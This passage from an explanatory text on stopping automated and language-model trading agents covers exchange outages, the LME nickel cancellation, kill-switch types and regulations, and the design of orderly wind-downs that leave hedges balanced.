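The fund has now bought back 6,000 coins at $72 when the market price was $70, so it has paid the $12,000 shortfall. It made $168,000 on that part of the short. But it still owns 10,000 coins and is short only 4,000, so 6,000 coins are unhedged.

If the price falls to $60 before the fund replaces the short, the fund loses another $60,000 that the full hedge would have prevented. If the price recovers to $90 instead, the fund makes an unplanned profit of $120,000 on the unhedged coins.

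An agent can reopen the short if the venue is still trading, but it first has to notice that the short has shrunk. An agent that tracks its position only by adding up its own orders won't notice, because none of its orders caused the change.

The fund would face more risk if its long leg were also a perpetual future, held on a second venue. It would then owe money there as the price fell, while its profit was on the first venue. Unless it could move that profit in time, the second venue might liquidate the long.

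Deleveraging may be better even for the winners, because a venue that owes more than it has may be unable to pay anyone in full. Closing part of the short limits the shortfall to $12,000. If the bankrupt long stayed open, the shortfall would grow by $6,000 with every further $1 fall. The hedged fund benefits less from deleveraging than a trader who was only betting on a fall, because the fund still owns its coins but has lost part of the short that protected them.

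Binance, the largest crypto exchange, later acknowledged technical problems and paid users about $283 million for some of the day's losses. It then promised another $300 million to users who had suffered forced liquidations, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025). These sums do not measure the losses caused by halts. Some users lost money while Binance was still open, because many coins appeared to trade there far below the prices quoted elsewhere.

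### The dYdX chain halt

dYdX, a smaller exchange for perpetual futures, stopped completely on the same day. It runs on its own blockchain, which a group of independent operators called validators keep going. dYdX's *October 2025* (2025), the exchange's review of the incident, gives the start as about 5:35 p.m. Eastern time and the return to normal operation as 1:41 a.m., roughly eight hours later.

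The halt began in a market that had its own collateral pool and insurance fund. A single liquidation covered every open position in that market, so the software tried to return the leftover collateral to the exchange's main pool. It did the steps in the wrong order and calculated a negative balance. This triggered a safety check that is meant to halt the whole blockchain when money is missing. The insurance fund had more than enough to cover the shortfall, so no money was missing and automatic deleveraging never started.

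The eight-hour halt stopped trading, liquidations and price updates in every dYdX market. A trader who was short on dYdX and long elsewhere still had a hedge, but couldn't change the dYdX position. If another exchange liquidated the long during the halt, the trader was left with a short they couldn't close.

dYdX invited users to submit claims by October 24 and promised to review each one. Blockchain.News' *dYdX (DYDX) Governance Vote Passes to Compensate Oct 10 Incident Users* (2025) reported on November 1 that the exchange's community had voted to pay compensation from the insurance fund.

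The baseline is fairly good for coins that kept trading elsewhere, since those prices approximate what dYdX would have shown if it had kept running. It is harder to know what each user would have done, because anyone who lost money can say afterwards that they would have sold near the top. The owner of a rule-based agent has better evidence, because replaying the agent on other exchanges' prices shows what trades it would have made.

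### Losses on restart

Reopening a venue can also cause losses. When dYdX restarted, some validators had not switched their price-feed software back on, so the exchange briefly used stale prices. Exchanges like dYdX use feed prices to decide which accounts to liquidate. If a coin has recovered from $70 to $75 but the feed still shows $70, the exchange may liquidate a long position that is safe at the current price. If the coin has fallen instead, an account that should be liquidated may stay open and lose more than its collateral.

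US exchanges had a related problem in 2015, when they could reopen a security before its new price bands arrived. Wilson and colleagues counted 4,059 trades outside the bands, in 453 securities. The bands usually arrived within milliseconds of the reopening, but an automated system can trade in that time.

Many securities also paused again soon after reopening. A fund could fall from $100 to $90 in the first 15 minutes of trading without leaving its 10% band. At 9:45 the band narrowed to 5%, so a recovering fund would hit the limit at about $94.50. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015) of the fund manager BlackRock report that pauses on the way up outnumbered those on the way down by 773 to 505. A trader who had sold short near the bottom might therefore have had to wait through several pauses before buying back, with the price higher after each one.

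The Investment Company Institute (ICI), which represents fund companies, concluded that the halts had worked but the reopenings had not. In January 2017 the SEC approved changes that partly fixed this (Federal Register, 2017). A pause now lasts until the security's main exchange reopens trading in it, even if that takes more than ten minutes, and no exchange may resume trading without price bands.

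In crypto lending, liquidations can also start before borrowers can respond. Suppose someone has borrowed $75,000 against $100,000 of the cryptocurrency ether, and the lending program allows liquidation once the loan exceeds 80% of the collateral's value. The blockchain stops for three hours, and ether falls 10% on other markets. When the chain restarts, the collateral is worth $90,000 and the loan is 83% of that. Repaying $3,000 would prevent liquidation, but the borrower couldn't do this during the outage. Automated liquidators may send transactions within seconds of the restart. If one of them repays half the loan and receives the usual reward of, say, 5%, the borrower loses $1,875.

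Aave, one of the largest crypto lending protocols, added a grace period for outages on networks where a single system, called a sequencer, orders transactions. After the sequencer comes back, Aave can block most liquidations for a set time, such as an hour, so that borrowers can repay or add collateral. It also blocks new borrowing during that time.

The protection depends on the loan's health factor, which is the collateral's value times the liquidation threshold, divided by the amount borrowed. Aave normally allows liquidation when the health factor is below 1, but during the grace period it must be below 0.95. In the example it is 90,000 × 0.8 ÷ 75,000, or 0.96, so the borrower has time to act. If ether had fallen by 12%, the health factor would be about 0.94 and liquidation could begin immediately.

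Aave limits the wait because delay is risky for lenders. If the collateral keeps losing value, it may become worth less than the loan. A later version also lets administrators set a grace period of up to four hours when they lift a pause on a particular asset.

A grace period helps only a borrower who can act during it. If the operator switched the agent off during the outage, the $3,000 will go unpaid unless the operator repays it manually.

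### The nickel suspension and its defence

The London Metal Exchange (LME) faced the largest known claims over a halt of this kind and gave the most detailed defence. Nickel prices rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Traders with large short positions bought nickel futures to limit their losses, which pushed the price up further. It doubled from about $50,000 a tonne at the close on March 7 to $101,365 soon after 6 a.m. the next day, then fell to around $80,000. The LME suspended nickel trading at 8:15 a.m. on March 8 and reopened it on March 16, almost eight days later, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2025).

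During the suspension, traders could not close their LME nickel futures. Anyone who had used them to hedge a stock of metal or a private contract could not adjust the hedge if that stock or contract changed. The LME did relieve traders of some duties by temporarily basing margin calls on the March 7 closing price and postponing deliveries due from March 9.

Just after noon on March 8, the LME also cancelled every nickel trade made that day, worth about $12 billion. This could damage a hedge more than the suspension did, because it removed a leg that traders believed they had completed. Suppose a trader had sold 100 tonnes on the LME at $80,000 a tonne and bought 100 tonnes privately at $78,000, for a profit of $200,000. Cancelling the LME sale leaves the trader holding the 100 tonnes. If the price then returns to $50,000, the trader loses $2.8 million.

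Two trading firms went to court over the cancellation. *Elliott Associates L.P. v The London Metal Exchange* (Swift and Bright, 2023) records that the hedge fund Elliott said it had lost $456 million in net profits and Jane Street said it had lost $15 million. Neither firm objected to the suspension, so these figures don't measure losses from being unable to trade for eight days. No court has tested the figures, because the High Court ruled for the exchange in 2023 before reaching the question of damages, and Elliott's last attempt to appeal failed in January 2025, according to the LME.

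Much of this money only moved from one trader to another. When a firm lost a sale at $80,000, the buyer no longer had to pay that price. The cancellation could reduce the market's total losses only if it prevented something worse, such as a series of defaults.

The LME argued that, at that morning's prices, trading firms would have owed $19.75 billion in extra margin by 9 a.m. It expected at least five of its members to default and thought four or more others were at risk. Elliott's baseline depends on its buyers, or the clearing house that guaranteed the trades, paying in full, which was less certain with that many defaults.

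This is a strong argument for suspending trading, but a weaker one for cancelling the trades. Elliott and Jane Street argued that the LME could have let the trades stand and calculated margin from the previous day's price. An estimate prepared that morning put the extra margin under this plan at only $750 million. The head of the clearing house objected that the plan might leave it with too little collateral, and thought some members could still default. The High Court found the LME's decision lawful and rational, but that doesn't mean it was the cheapest option.

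The LME also had another alternative to a halt, price bands that automatically rejected orders too far from recent prices. At 4:49 a.m. on March 8, with the price at $60,000, junior staff in Hong Kong switched off the nickel bands because the bands were blocking genuine trades. The price peaked less than 80 minutes later. The FCA found that the price could not have risen so far in that time if the bands had worked as originally designed, and fined the LME £9.2 million. If the staff had left the original bands in place, the margin calls that morning would probably have been smaller, and Elliott would have made fewer of the high-priced sales that the LME later cancelled.

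## The immediate halt

When the LME suspended nickel, it stopped every trader in that market. An operator can stop a single agent with one of several narrower controls, each of which leaves the account in a different state. One blocks new orders, another cancels open orders, and a third only breaks the agent's connection to the market. People call all of these "stopping the agent," so an operator and a broker can agree to stop it and still expect different results.

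In an immediate halt, the agent stops all trading actions, including closing positions, completing hedges and changing order prices. The definition covers only the agent's own actions, so a halt is immediate whether the agent's resting orders stay at the venue or the operator, broker or venue cancels them. Whoever orders a halt has to specify which accounts and venues it covers, what happens to resting orders, and who can let the agent trade again.

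### Five ways to stop an agent

| Action | What it prevents | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking new orders | Any order that arrives after the block | Positions, and resting orders that can still fill |
| Cancelling resting orders | Later fills of those orders | Positions, now without their protective stop orders, and an agent that can still send new orders |
| Cutting the connection | Messages between the agent and the venue | Positions, and resting orders unless the venue cancels them |
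| Revoking credentials | Access with that password or key | Positions, resting orders, and any other keys the agent has |
| Selling everything | Further gains and losses, once every trade has filled | Cash, trading costs, and anything that found no buyer |

An operator who wants both a block and a cancellation should start with the block. Otherwise, a running agent may detect that its order is gone and send it again, because the trade is still unfinished according to its records.

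Cutting the connection also stops information from reaching the agent. Suppose the last 600 Southern shares in the bank trade sell while the connection is down. If the agent reconnects and relies on its own records, which show only 400 sold, it may sell another 600.

Revoking credentials is a standard way to stop other kinds of AI agents. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* quotes security specialists who recommend giving each agent its own identity, so that a company can revoke one agent's access without affecting the others. One of them, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular, also favours credentials that expire after a set time. An expired credential is harmless for most office software, but it can cause an immediate halt to a trading agent without anyone deciding to stop it. If the agent buys one leg of a trade at 2:59 and its access expires at 3:00, it may be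 unable to complete the trade.

Closing every position requires more trading, so it is not an immediate halt. In the bank trade, it would mean selling 1,000 Northern shares and buying back 400 Southern, and if one trade finished first, the account would be exposed to price changes in the other stock. It would also sell any shares the owner had meant to keep.

### Orders in flight

An order is in flight from the moment the agent sends it until the venue confirms what happened to it. A block at the operator's end cannot recall an order sent a millisecond earlier, and a cancellation can arrive too late to stop it.

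In the bank trade, the operator's cancellation may reach the exchange at almost the same moment as someone else's order to buy Southern. If the cancellation arrives first, the account has sold 400 shares. If a buy order for all 600 remaining shares arrives first, the hedge is complete and there is nothing left to cancel. If a buy order for 250 arrives first, the account has sold 650. The operator can't know which of these has happened until the exchange reports back.

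Acting before the report arrives can leave the account unhedged in the opposite direction. Suppose the operator sends the cancellation and, without waiting, sells 600 Southern shares by hand to finish the hedge. If the old order had already filled, the account has now sold 1,600 Southern shares against 1,000 of Northern. It again has a net bet of $30,000, this time that bank shares will fall.

### Protective stop orders

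A protective stop order limits the loss on a position. A trader who holds 1,000 shares at $50 might place an order to sell them if the price falls to $47. Until the price falls that far, the stop is a resting order, so a control that cancels all resting orders removes it.

If the shares then fall to $40 before anyone looks, the account loses $10,000. The stop would have sold at about $47 for a loss of $3,000, so the halt caused the other $7,000. The loss caused by the halt depends on how the price moves. If bad news overnight makes the shares open at $42, the stop would have sold near $42, so if they later fall to $40, the halt adds only about $2,000 to the loss. If the shares dip to $46 and recover to $52, the owner is $5,000 better off without the stop.

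Leaving every stop in place is also risky. Suppose the agent holds 1,000 shares with a protective stop at $47, and the operator sells the shares by hand but leaves the stop active. If the price later falls to $47, the stop sells 1,000 shares that the account no longer owns. In an account that permits short selling, this opens a short position of $47,000. Each protective stop should therefore stay in place until its position is closed and then be cancelled, so the operator needs a record of which stop belongs to which position.

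Some agents never send their stop orders to a venue. Their own software watches the price and sends an ordinary sell order when the price reaches the chosen level. These stop orders disappear when the software shuts down, even if nobody cancels anything, and the venue's list of resting orders won't show that they are missing.

### Thirteen days without working stops

Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) studied a period when stops of this kind were off at their company, Hygentra, which develops trading agents. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* analyses 2,627 positions that four Hygentra agents closed between February 12 and August 27. The agents traded mainly cryptocurrency perpetual futures. For each trade, a language model chose the coin, direction, stop-loss and profit target, and a separate program called the engine opened and closed the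 position. About 18% of the positions involved real orders, all from July 21 onwards, and the rest were simulated at live prices.

From August 13 to 25, a setting that the company had changed during a systems migration kept the engine from executing stops and profit targets. The agents could still enter trades, although one opened nothing after August 11. This failure was riskier than an immediate halt, which would have disabled the same exits but also prevented new positions. It was also a bad time to hold a short position without a stop, since Bitcoin rose 7.1% on August 19 and 7.3% on August 21. More than half of all the agents' trades were shorts.

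Thirty positions closed by other means during the outage, mostly through software that corrected the engine's records. Without them, the trend-following agent's summed returns fall from 37.0 to 29.6 percentage points, and the breakout agent's fall from a gain of 9.9 points to a loss of 4.7. The other two agents' totals keep the same sign, one positive and one negative. These figures add up the percentage return on each trade and do not measure the growth of an account.

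The affected trades therefore added 7.4 points to one agent's result and 14.6 to the other's. These figures compare each trade with no trade at all. The effect of switching off the exits is the difference between what each trade made and what it would have made with its stop and target working. A position that gained 3% during the outage might otherwise have reached its target and closed at 2.5%, or hit its stop and lost 1% before the price recovered. Naja and colleagues don't estimate this difference. Someone could attempt to do so from the published trade records, which include each position's opening stop, but would also need detailed prices and a way to reproduce stops that moved during the trade.

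The records suggest that no position ran up a huge loss. Over the six and a half months, losses beyond the declared stops came to 38.7 percentage points out of 1,570.5, and the worst single trade lost 5.1%. However, when the engine resumed, it recorded overdue stops at their declared prices, so some recorded losses may be too small. Thirty trades in one fortnight are also too few to show whether missing stops usually cost money.

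### The European rule

The main European requirement for a kill switch is Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the industry calls RTS 6. It applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. As an emergency measure, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all venues it uses. It must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

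Article 12 does not mention positions. It also does not require the firm to block new orders, so cancelling orders under it would not by itself stop an algorithm that kept replacing them.

Other articles cover part of the gap. Under Article 14, a firm's continuity plans must include arrangements for shutting down an algorithm and another way to manage outstanding orders and positions, and the firm must test the plans every year. The firm must also be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading conditions. That requirement protects the market rather than the firm. A small firm could abandon half a hedge and lose a large part of its capital without affecting any market price.

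Articles 16 and 17 provide for an "orderly withdrawal from the market" as one response to an alert or a breached limit, but neither lists the steps. Article 17 requires a firm to compare its own trading logs with the records of its venues, brokers and clearing firms, and to do so in real time if they supply the data that quickly. An operator who follows that rule after a halt will find out whether the 600 Southern shares sold.

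The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, explains the requirement in *Kill functionality* (2017). A single decision must be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders, or any subset of them, immediately, but the firm doesn't need one button that controls all its systems. Because the firm may withdraw only a subset, one whose systems can tell protective stops from other orders may leave the stops in place, cancel the rest, and still be using its kill switch as the rule intends.

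ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) adds that firms should consider retesting an algorithm after changing its kill-switch logic, retraining a machine-learning component or replacing an outside provider. Firms should also define in advance how they will respond to alerts from real-time monitoring. Responses may include cancelling orders, withdrawing from the market or using the kill switch, and can apply to an algorithm in one instrument or everywhere it trades.

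The briefing also says that a firm using an algorithm from someone else should be able to suspend or end the trading unconditionally, without the provider's consent. If an agent is built on another company's language model, cutting off the model would stop new decisions but would not cancel orders at the exchange, so the firm needs its own way to cancel them. Like Article 12, the briefing gives no guidance on the positions that remain after a halt.

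### Kill switches at CME and Cboe

Exchanges offer kill switches of their own, which work even if the trading firm's systems have failed. According to CME Group's *Kill Switch*, a clearing firm at CME can block all order entry and cancel all working orders in a single step. It can apply the switch to all its connections or only to selected ones, and can also give access to the trading firms it clears for.

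The CME switch acts on connections rather than order types, so a firm could protect its stop orders by setting up a separate connection for them beforehand and leaving it out of the halt. A clearing firm can only stop activity that it guarantees, so if a trader clears two legs of a hedge through different firms, one firm can halt its leg while the other leg keeps trading.

The CME switch also doesn't cancel orders that stay valid beyond the current day if it is used while their market is closed, and those orders could fill when the market reopens. CME offers the service on a best-efforts basis and advises firms to confirm the status of their orders with its operations desk.

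Cboe's *Kill Switch Control* describes the kill switch at the Cboe Futures Exchange. A trading firm or its clearing firm can trigger it from a web page or through software. The switch rejects new orders and can also cancel open ones. The user chooses whether it applies to futures, options or both. If a trader hedges options with futures, halting only futures would block the hedge while options trading continued.

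CME Group identifies who can start a halt but not who can lift it, although the rejection message shows whether the trading firm, the clearing firm or the exchange imposed it. At Cboe, the only way to reset the switch is to contact the exchange's trade desk. This prevents a faulty program from switching itself back on, but a trader who needs one more order to complete a hedge has to call the desk first.

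A Cboe halt also ends automatically when the exchange restarts its system for the next trading segment. If an operator has used the switch but left the agent running, the agent may resume trading in the next session without anyone having decided that it was safe.

### Cancel-on-disconnect

An agent can lose its connection without anybody ordering a halt. Many exchanges offer cancel-on-disconnect, a service that tries to cancel a trader's resting orders when the connection fails. The exchange may detect the failure from a network error or because the trader's system stops sending the regular signals that show it is connected.

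The Futures Industry Association (FIA), a trade group for derivatives brokers, exchanges and trading firms, thinks automatic cancellation should be optional. Its *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024) recommends that each trader decide whether automatic cancellation would reduce risk or add to it. A market maker would usually want it, because when the price moves, others can trade profitably against quotes the market maker can no longer update. A trader whose only resting order is a protective stop would usually prefer to keep that order.

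Cancel-on-disconnect can also unbalance a hedge, because it applies to one connection at a time. Suppose the agent in the bank trade sends its Northern orders through one connection and its Southern orders through another, and has filled 400 shares of each when the Southern connection fails. The exchange cancels the remaining Southern order, but the Northern order stays open and fills. The account ends up with 1,000 Northern shares against 400 Southern, the same $30,000 imbalance as before, even though neither the agent nor the operator made a mistake.

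Traders who reach an exchange through a broker often can't use the service. If a trader's link to the broker fails, the exchange doesn't detect the failure because the broker's own link to the exchange is still working. According to FIA, brokers typically don't pass the disconnection on, and the trader has to ask the broker to cancel the orders manually. FIA also recommends that exchanges provide a channel for viewing and cancelling orders that doesn't depend on the connection used for trading.

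### The FIA's letter and Regulation AT

In 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital flooded the US stock market with unintended orders. The next year, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, asked whether it should require kill switches. In its reply, FIA (2013) called kill switches an effective last resort but warned that the popular idea of a "red button" could add risk to the system.

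Part of the warning was that a switch that blocks every message also blocks orders that would make the trader safer, such as the missing leg of a hedge. The association therefore wanted staff to be able to accept or reject orders one at a time and, where possible, to let traders keep reducing their positions. It recommended written procedures on when to block new orders, when to cancel existing ones and who must approve each step.

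Another concern was that several customers may reach an exchange through one broker's connection. A switch that acts on the whole connection would also halt customers who had done nothing wrong, whatever positions they held.

The association also wanted brokers to contact a trader before using the switch, for instance when losses or exposure reached 25%, 50% and 75% of a limit. A trader with that much notice could finish a hedge before the halt. Brokers' staff would still have the authority to act without reaching anyone if the danger was immediate.

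The letter gives no figures on how often kill switches had caused losses, and the association had an interest in the outcome because its members would have had to pay for any new requirements. The point about blocked hedges doesn't depend on such figures, because it follows from the arithmetic of an incomplete hedge. The letter's argument that a kill switch is redundant where good checks screen every order is weaker. Those checks stop orders that break a limit, but an agent that has misread its instructions can buy the wrong shares for hours without breaking one.

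The CFTC proposed Regulation AT in December 2015, a detailed set of rules that would have prescribed risk controls at trading firms, brokers and exchanges. After receiving 73 comment letters, the agency issued a simpler version in November 2016 and received 27 more. Many commenters objected to a uniform list of controls. One of the most disputed provisions would have let the agency demand trading firms' source code without a subpoena.

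The CFTC's commissioners voted 3–2 in June 2020 to abandon the plan (*Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal*, 2020). They instead proposed broad principles that would require exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading. Chairman Heath Tarbert's three examples of such disruptions included a market maker whose orders suddenly stop. Under that approach, an exchange has to consider the harm a halt can do to other traders as well as the harm a runaway program can do.

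### Disconnecting a retail agent

Retail customers have fewer controls than a clearing firm, and brokers' documents explain those controls less fully. Robinhood's public guide to outside agents recommends disconnecting and reconnecting to fix connection problems, but it doesn't explain what happens to open orders when an agent disconnects. A customer who disconnects the agent in the middle of a two-part trade has halted it, perhaps without realizing it.

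The terms for employees who tested Robinhood's own agent are more explicit. Submitted orders stay in place when the user disables the agent, pauses or deletes an automation, or switches trade approvals back on. An automation is a task that the agent runs on a schedule or when the market meets some condition. Leaving the app does not stop an automation, which can keep trading without approval until the user pauses or deletes it. These terms covered a test version, so the public product may differ.

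To be sure of a complete halt under such terms, a customer would need to:

1. Pause every automation and disconnect the agent, so that it can't replace the orders the customer is about to cancel.
2. Open the account's order list and cancel the resting orders one by one, keeping any stop that still protects a position.
3. Wait for the broker to confirm each cancellation, and then check the positions.

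The customer then has to work out what the remaining positions were for. Robinhood says its support team can compare a customer's instructions to an agent with what the agent did, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*. The company presents this as a way to resolve disputes. The comparison might also help a customer reconstruct a half-finished plan, but probably not quickly enough to complete a hedge while prices are moving.

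### The AI Kill Switch Act

A halt can also begin at the company that runs the language model. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the US government order such a halt. On November 26 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year's session, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

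The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year by offering others an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the system down completely.

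The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a serious incident. Such incidents include unintended behaviour by an AI system that causes at least $100 million in economic damage, as a trading agent conceivably could, and interference with a lawful instruction to shut down. A company that defied an order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

The threshold would cover large model developers but probably not most brokers. Robinhood's agent accounts hold well under $500 million in total, so the company is very unlikely to have earned that much from them.

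Suppose the government orders a developer to stop the model behind the bank trade. The agent's program may still be running on its owner's computer, with a valid connection to the broker, but it gets an error message when it requests its next action from the model. The order for 600 Southern shares stays at the exchange. The broker has not blocked or cancelled anything, and may not know that the model has stopped.

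The bill has no provision for actions that an AI system has started but not finished. The closest is a list of measures the department must consider when writing the detailed rules, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. A backup could help a trading agent if it could read the agent's saved plan and the account's current positions. An earlier version of the model might interpret the same plan differently.

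The department would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. It might therefore make allowances for a large trading system, but it is unlikely to do so for one customer's incomplete hedge.

After the department issues an order, the company must tell users about it and how it may affect them as soon as practicable. The bill doesn't require this notice to come before the shutdown. The company can ask the department to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The company faces a possible penalty of $20 million a day, so it has a strong reason to stop the model before notifying users.

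An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so the department could give users time to close their positions. The bill does not require it to do so, and officials could take open positions into account only if they knew the model was being used for trading.

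## The orderly halt and its list of permitted actions

An orderly halt lets an agent finish a short list of tasks before it loses permission to trade. Its design has five parts: a trigger, the allowed actions, limits on each action, a deadline, and a required end state. An instruction to "wind down safely" without a list of allowed actions would leave the agent to decide what is safe, even though the operator may be stopping it because its judgement has failed. Without the deadline and the end state, the agent could keep trading indefinitely.

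For the bank trade, the operator might write this plan before the agent starts. When someone presses the switch, the agent may sell up to 600 more Southern shares at $49.80 or better. After six minutes it must cancel whatever it hasn't sold, and it may then sell Northern shares until the two legs match. It may trade nothing else. The wind-down ends when the legs are within 20 shares of each other and no orders remain, or after 15 minutes at the latest. If the legs still don't match by then, the agent stops and alerts the operator.

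An orderly halt can end with positions still open. The matched bank positions carry little risk overnight, so the agent can leave both open. The options dealer's book is riskier to leave open because its hedge needs adjusting whenever the share price moves. In a workable end state, the account can go without trading until a person next checks it, and someone is responsible for any margin call or expiry before then.

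### The permitted actions

Cancelling orders that would add risk usually comes first, because it is quick and normally costs little. The agent has to check which orders would add risk before cancelling any. In the bank trade, the resting order for 600 Southern shares is the missing part of the hedge, so under the plan the agent keeps it. It would cancel an order to buy another 500 Northern shares.

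Completing a missing leg makes sense when the halt interrupted a sound trade. The market in that leg must be open, and the two prices must still move together. If another bank has just made a takeover bid for Southern, Southern's price will follow the bid instead of the banking sector, and selling more of it will no longer hedge the position in Northern.

Unwinding the filled leg makes sense when the trade was a mistake or the agent can't trade the other leg. The agent can close the whole trade, or it can sell only the 600 unmatched Northern shares and keep 400 shares on each side.

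When both legs are open for trading, the choice between completing and unwinding the pair may depend on cost. Suppose that stocks A and B from the earlier example cost 0.3% and 0.05% to trade, and that the agent stopped with $10 million of A and a $4 million short in B. Completing the pair by shorting another $6 million of B costs $3,000, while unwinding by selling $6 million of A costs $18,000. But completing leaves a larger pair to close later. If the operator plans to close everything within a few days, the total cost is $38,000 if the agent completes the pair first and $32,000 if it unwinds first.

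A static hedge is a single protective trade that needs no adjustment. If the options dealer sold its calls at a strike price of $50, the agent could buy calls on the same 10,000 shares at $55, with the same expiry, and then sell the 5,000 shares it holds. However far the share price rises, the dealer will owe at most $5 a share, or $50,000, on the two sets of calls. The agent must buy the calls first, because selling the shares first would leave the dealer unprotected against a rise. For a mixed basket of shares, the hedge might be a short position of the same size in index futures. If the futures are as volatile as the basket and have a correlation of 0.9 with it, the hedge removes about 55% of the basket's standard deviation.

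Selling on a schedule suits a position that is too large to sell at once. The plan might allow 5,000 shares every ten minutes above a minimum price, so the agent makes no decisions about timing. The schedule's length is a separate choice, since fast selling costs more and slow selling leaves the account exposed for longer.

The agent's owner can also transfer a position to someone better able to manage it, such as another trading desk. For a private contract, this usually requires a novation, which replaces the contract with an equivalent one between the remaining party and a new party. A transfer avoids selling into a weak market, but a person has to negotiate it, and the new holder will probably want payment for taking on the risk.

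The last permitted action is to hold the positions and call a person. This is the best choice when the agent can't tell whether a trade would help, such as when its records disagree with the broker's or its prices are out of date. The alert should list the positions, show which ones belong together and give the next deadline. If nobody answers, the account is no better off than after an immediate halt, so the plan should name a second person to call.

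### Why a trade can be offset but not undone

Unwinding a trade does not put the account back where it started. Database designers have a similar problem. A database transaction is a group of changes that the system makes together. If a transaction fails partway, the system can restore the old values. This becomes difficult once other transactions have used the new values, because the system would have to reverse those transactions too, and then any that relied on them.

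Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, analysed another approach, in which a new transaction offsets an earlier one and leaves in place what other transactions have done since. In their everyday example, a customer returns goods to a shop. The shop can give a refund, but it may already have ordered replacement stock and added the customer to a mailing list. Its records will be consistent again, though they may differ from what they would have been without the purchase.

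A filled order has also affected other people. Whoever sold the Northern shares to the agent may have spent the money or closed a hedge. If the agent bought 1,000 shares at $50.00 and sells them at $49.60, it no longer holds the shares but has lost $400, before fees. An exchange can sometimes cancel a trade, as the LME did with nickel in 2022, but that can break other traders' hedges, which is the kind of knock-on damage that compensation is meant to avoid.

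Korth and colleagues also require a compensating transaction to finish once it has begun, since abandoning it would make no sense. A database can keep retrying until the transaction succeeds, but a trading agent can't guarantee that it will finish winding down its positions, because every sale needs a buyer. Its plan must therefore cover a wind-down that fails halfway.

Software engineers often split a long transaction into steps and write in advance an action to offset each one if a later step fails. A trading agent could do the same. Before buying Northern, it would record that it should sell the unmatched Northern shares if the Southern sale fails. This would be especially useful with a language-model agent, because the operator might otherwise have to reconstruct the agent's plan from its notes.

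### What counts as reducing risk

The agent, or preferably a separate program that checks its orders, has to decide whether a proposed order reduces risk. The simplest rule accepts only reduce-only orders, which can shrink a position in one instrument but cannot enlarge or reverse it. The stock A and stock B example shows where this rule fails. The risk figures use the formula in the section on how a halt can cause a loss, with a daily volatility of 2% and a correlation of 0.98.

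| Positions before the order | Order | Reduce-only? | Daily standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million of A, $10 million short in B | Buy back all of B | Yes | Rises from $40,000 to $200,000 |
| $10 million of A, $4 million short in B | Buy back all of B | Yes | Rises from $123,000 to $200,000 |
| $10 million of A, $4 million short in B | Sell $6 million more of B | No | Falls from $123,000 to $40,000 |
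| $10 million of A, $4 million short in B | Sell $6 million of A | Yes | Falls from $123,000 to $16,000 |

A reduce-only rule would allow both of the purchases that remove the hedge but would block the sale that completes it. It would also allow the sale of A, which reduces risk the most. The agent could therefore still reduce the account's risk, but the rule gives it no way to tell the best order from the worst.

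A portfolio-level test measures the risk of all the positions together. Before the agent sends one or more orders, the checking program confirms two things:

1. If every order fills, the portfolio will have less risk than it has now.
2. Whichever orders fill, wholly or in part, the risk will stay below a ceiling that the operator has set in advance.

The second condition matters because the price may move away after the first fill, leaving the rest of the order unfilled. With a single order and this measure of risk, the first condition is enough to ensure that no partial fill leaves the account riskier than before. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) follows a U-shaped curve as the short in B grows, so if filling the whole order would lower the variance, filling any part of it would too.

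Two orders can fail the test even if their combined result would pass. Suppose the agent wants to close the complete hedge by selling all of A and buying back all of B. The risk is zero if both orders fill, but $200,000 if only one does. In the worst case, each order is always either completely filled or not filled at all, so the program only has to check four cases for two orders. FIA similarly recommends that limits on a trader's position during the day count working orders as if they had already filled.

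If the ceiling is set at the account's present risk, the agent can hardly unwind a good hedge. Selling the first $1 million of A would raise the standard deviation from $40,000 to about $42,900 until the agent bought back the same amount of B. With a ceiling of $50,000, the agent could close the pair in alternating lots of up to $1.7 million at first.

The test depends on the correlation between the stocks. If the account holds *a* dollars of A, increasing the short in B from *b₀* to *b₁* reduces risk only when

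ρ > (b₀ + b₁) / 2a

For completing the hedge, this again gives a threshold of 0.7. Increasing the short from $4 million to $6 million requires only 0.5, so the first part of the missing leg is the safest to add. An operator who doubts the estimate of 0.98 could have the program use 0.6 instead. The agent could then increase the short only to just under $8 million.

The test also needs accurate position records. Suppose the agent's records show a short of $4 million, but the resting order for the other $6 million has already filled, so the actual short is $10 million. The program approves another sale of $6 million because it calculates that the risk will fall to $40,000. The account ends up $16 million short, and its risk rises from $40,000 to about $130,000. The agent should therefore confirm its positions with the broker before each new order.

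A venue can apply a reduce-only rule without estimating correlation or knowing what the trader holds elsewhere. A broker that can see only the short position in B has no basis for letting the agent increase it. Reduce-only orders are also useful within a portfolio-level test because they prevent the agent from selling more of A than it owns. Neither the reduce-only rule nor the portfolio-level test measures the cash a trade will need, and Metallgesellschaft's oil hedges showed that a position taken to reduce risk can still exhaust a company's cash.

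### From the halt order to the restart

An orderly halt can be written as a state machine, which lists the conditions the system can be in and the events that move it from one to another.

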